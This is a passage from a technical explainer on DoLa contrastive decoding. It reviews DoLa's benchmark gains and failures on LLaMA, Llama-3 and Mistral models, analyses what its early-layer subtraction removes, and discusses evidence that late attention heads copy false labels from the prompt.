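| "the" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.69 |
| "Liberty" | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 | 5.70 |
| "an" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 1.61 |
| "granite" | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 2,000 | discarded |

Ordinary decoding would pick "the", but DoLa picks "Liberty". Without step 3, "granite" would win, although the model considers it unlikely.

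If the early layer output the unigram distribution, the ratio would measure how much more likely a token is given the prompt than in the corpus overall. DoLa would then remove a frequency prior almost by definition. Whether it does so in practice depends on what the early layer decodes to.

### The original gains

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the first LLaMA models, mainly with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives percentages of answers without and with DoLa.

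| Model | Truthful and informative | Truthful | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9, 40.8 | 30.4, 42.1 | 2.9, 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4, 44.6 | 38.8, 48.8 | 6.7, 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7, 49.1 | 62.5, 56.4 | 38.1, 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8, 49.2 | 50.2, 54.3 | 19.1, 4.8 |

The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose by 12 to 17 points, but the gain did not always reflect better factual knowledge. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-33B improved most on the combined score because it gave this reply less often, while its share of truthful answers fell. The prompt suggests this reply, so a repetition penalty that counts words in the prompt could have made it rarer even without subtracting early-layer predictions.

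DoLa produced smaller gains on other tests, adding 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, and 1 to 3 points on school maths in all but the smallest model. In GPT-2 Medium, it reduced accuracy at choosing the correct continuation of a news text from 41.0 to 22.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

### Results on newer models

*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared DoLa on newer models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The paper proposes a rival method, but it used whichever bucket worked better for DoLa on each task. The table gives percentages without and with DoLa.

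| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 37.3, 52.6 | 59.8, 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.9, 79.1 | 78.2, 78.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 67.0, 67.3 | 65.6, 65.5 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4, 73.4 | 73.7, 71.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.2, 78.2 | 51.6, 50.5 |

DoLa still made answers on TruthfulQA more informative, but not more truthful. On the other tests, its effect ranged from a loss of almost 3 points to a gain of 1.

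*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found no gain from DoLa even on TruthfulQA's combined score. Seven versions of DoLa, using different layers, scored between 58.0 and 60.0 per cent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 61.0 per cent for greedy decoding. With only 200 questions, the gaps are two to six answers, too few to show that DoLa does harm. But a gain of 12 points would probably have been visible, since asking the model to reason step by step produced one of that size on the same questions. Sun used a new implementation of DoLa and a different judge from the original study, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

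DoLa also does little to remove errors that a model makes with high confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. These errors were 10 to 35 times as common in instruction-tuned models as in their base versions. None of the five defences tested, including DoLa, removed more than about 8 per cent of these errors while keeping at least 97 per cent of the correct answers.

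DoLa's cut-off makes this almost inevitable. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, all other tokens together have 0.05, which is less than a tenth of 0.95. Step 3 discards them all, so DoLa picks the wrong token whatever the early layer predicts. The same happens whenever the top probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

Huang and colleagues also found a problem with the idea behind DoLa. In Mistral-7B, the logit lens showed confident wrong answers pulling ahead only in about the last 15 per cent of the layers, and confident correct answers settling at a similar depth. A late rise in probability therefore doesn't distinguish knowledge from error, at least among confident answers.

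### What DoLa subtracts

DoLa uses the logit lens, not the tuned lens, to get predictions from early layers. Gupta and colleagues found that the logit lens gives mostly rare tokens at those layers, so subtracting its predictions would not systematically penalise common tokens such as "the".

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early prediction contains almost nothing to subtract. Yu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 11.75 nats for it on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. The maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the distribution was nearly uniform. On average, its top 25 tokens and the output's top 25 had fewer than one token in common.

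Subtracting a uniform distribution adds the same constant to every score. In the Statue of Liberty example, if every token had an early probability of 0.00001, the ratios for "the", "Liberty" and "an" would be 40,000, 30,000 and 10,000, and "the" would still rank first. DoLa's effect on this model's TruthfulQA answers must therefore come from small differences between the early probabilities or from another part of the set-up, such as the repetition penalty.

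The choice of layer did not adapt to the token. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the largest divergence was consistently at the lowest layer in the bucket (layer 0 or layer 16). When the lens cannot decode a layer, it produces a nearly uniform distribution, which differs greatly from any confident output, so the selection rule tends to pick such layers.

The original LLaMA results have a different problem, which is that many of the subtracted layers were not early. For TruthfulQA, validation always selected the top bucket, which in the 80-layer LLaMA-65B contained layers 60 to 79. When Chuang and colleagues used one fixed layer for the multiple-choice version, validation selected layer 30 of 32 in LLaMA-7B and layer 38 of 40 in LLaMA-13B. By that depth, context has replaced most of the early predictions. Lower buckets worked better for long passages and reasoning.

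One variant of DoLa comes closer to subtracting an early prior because it always subtracts the prediction from layer 0, where the state contains only the current token. In LLaMA-7B, this variant raised the share of probability on true answers in the multiple-choice test from 40.6 to 61.7 per cent, almost as high as full DoLa (63.8). It might have removed a crude guess based on the current token.

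Another possible explanation is the scoring method. The researchers left out the final softmax for this test, and full DoLa reached only 52.2 per cent with the softmax included. Without it, subtracting a nearly uniform distribution over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens adds about 10 to the score of every token in an answer. If the scores are summed over the answer, longer answers gain an advantage unrelated to frequency. Subtracting an exactly uniform distribution would be a simple control for this.

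Later methods mostly change what they subtract. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose the layer, and the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes a method that extrapolates token probabilities beyond the last layer. PruneCD skips a few layers but runs the rest of the model. This gives a much more informative prediction, with an entropy of 2.27 and 15.5 of the top 25 tokens in common with the output. PruneCD raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on school maths from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent, but on general knowledge only from 67.0 to 67.5. These gains reveal little about early-layer predictions, because PruneCD subtracts the output of a model with layers missing.

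DoLa's gains are therefore weak evidence that early frequency priors influence the final output. Because the method probably removes little frequency information, its failures are also weak evidence against that influence. Removing the frequency direction from the final state is a more direct test, and it corrected few factual errors.

A better test based on DoLa would subtract the unigram distribution itself, then check whether the errors it corrected were common tokens. Even a clear success would not show that the preference for common tokens began in early layers, because DoLa adjusts the scores after the last layer and could equally well be compensating for a bias in the output head.

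### When stopping early gives better answers

DoLa is based on the assumption that later layers improve the answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a case where later layers make it worse. They gave models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, whose labels were all consistently wrong. They then removed the later layers and decoded the answer with the logit lens.

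The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, in per cent. The cut came after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | False examples: full model, later layers removed | Correct examples: full model, later layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4, 47.7 | 65.5, 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0, 44.6 | 54.2, 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2, 46.1 | 61.7, 62.2 |

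Standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain in this table is clearly larger than chance. However, stopping at a suitable layer worked better than running all the layers in all 11 models tested, including instruction-tuned ones, and in Llama2-7B it did so on all 14 datasets.

Accuracy with true and false examples was similar in the early layers and diverged around the middle of the network. Late attention caused most of the loss of accuracy in GPT-J. Removing only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6 per cent, whereas removing only the late feed-forward blocks left it at 38.0 per cent.

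Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Removing five such heads from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between true and false examples, while removing five random heads barely helped. They chose these heads using a separate toy task, so the heads' role was not specific to the datasets in the main test.

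These errors come from false information in the prompt, which late heads copy into the answer. Subtracting the intermediate prediction would tend to make them worse. If an intermediate layer gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, and the output reverses the two, the right label's DoLa score is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and the wrong label's is +0.41. DoLa would therefore favor the wrong label because its probability rose after the intermediate layer.

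The result does not rule out an early frequency prior, partly because of how the researchers measured accuracy. On tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset. This cancels any constant preference for one label, including one from its frequency in the training text. The experiment shows that late layers can introduce an error that was absent halfway through the network, but it cannot show whether a constant early preference also reached the output.
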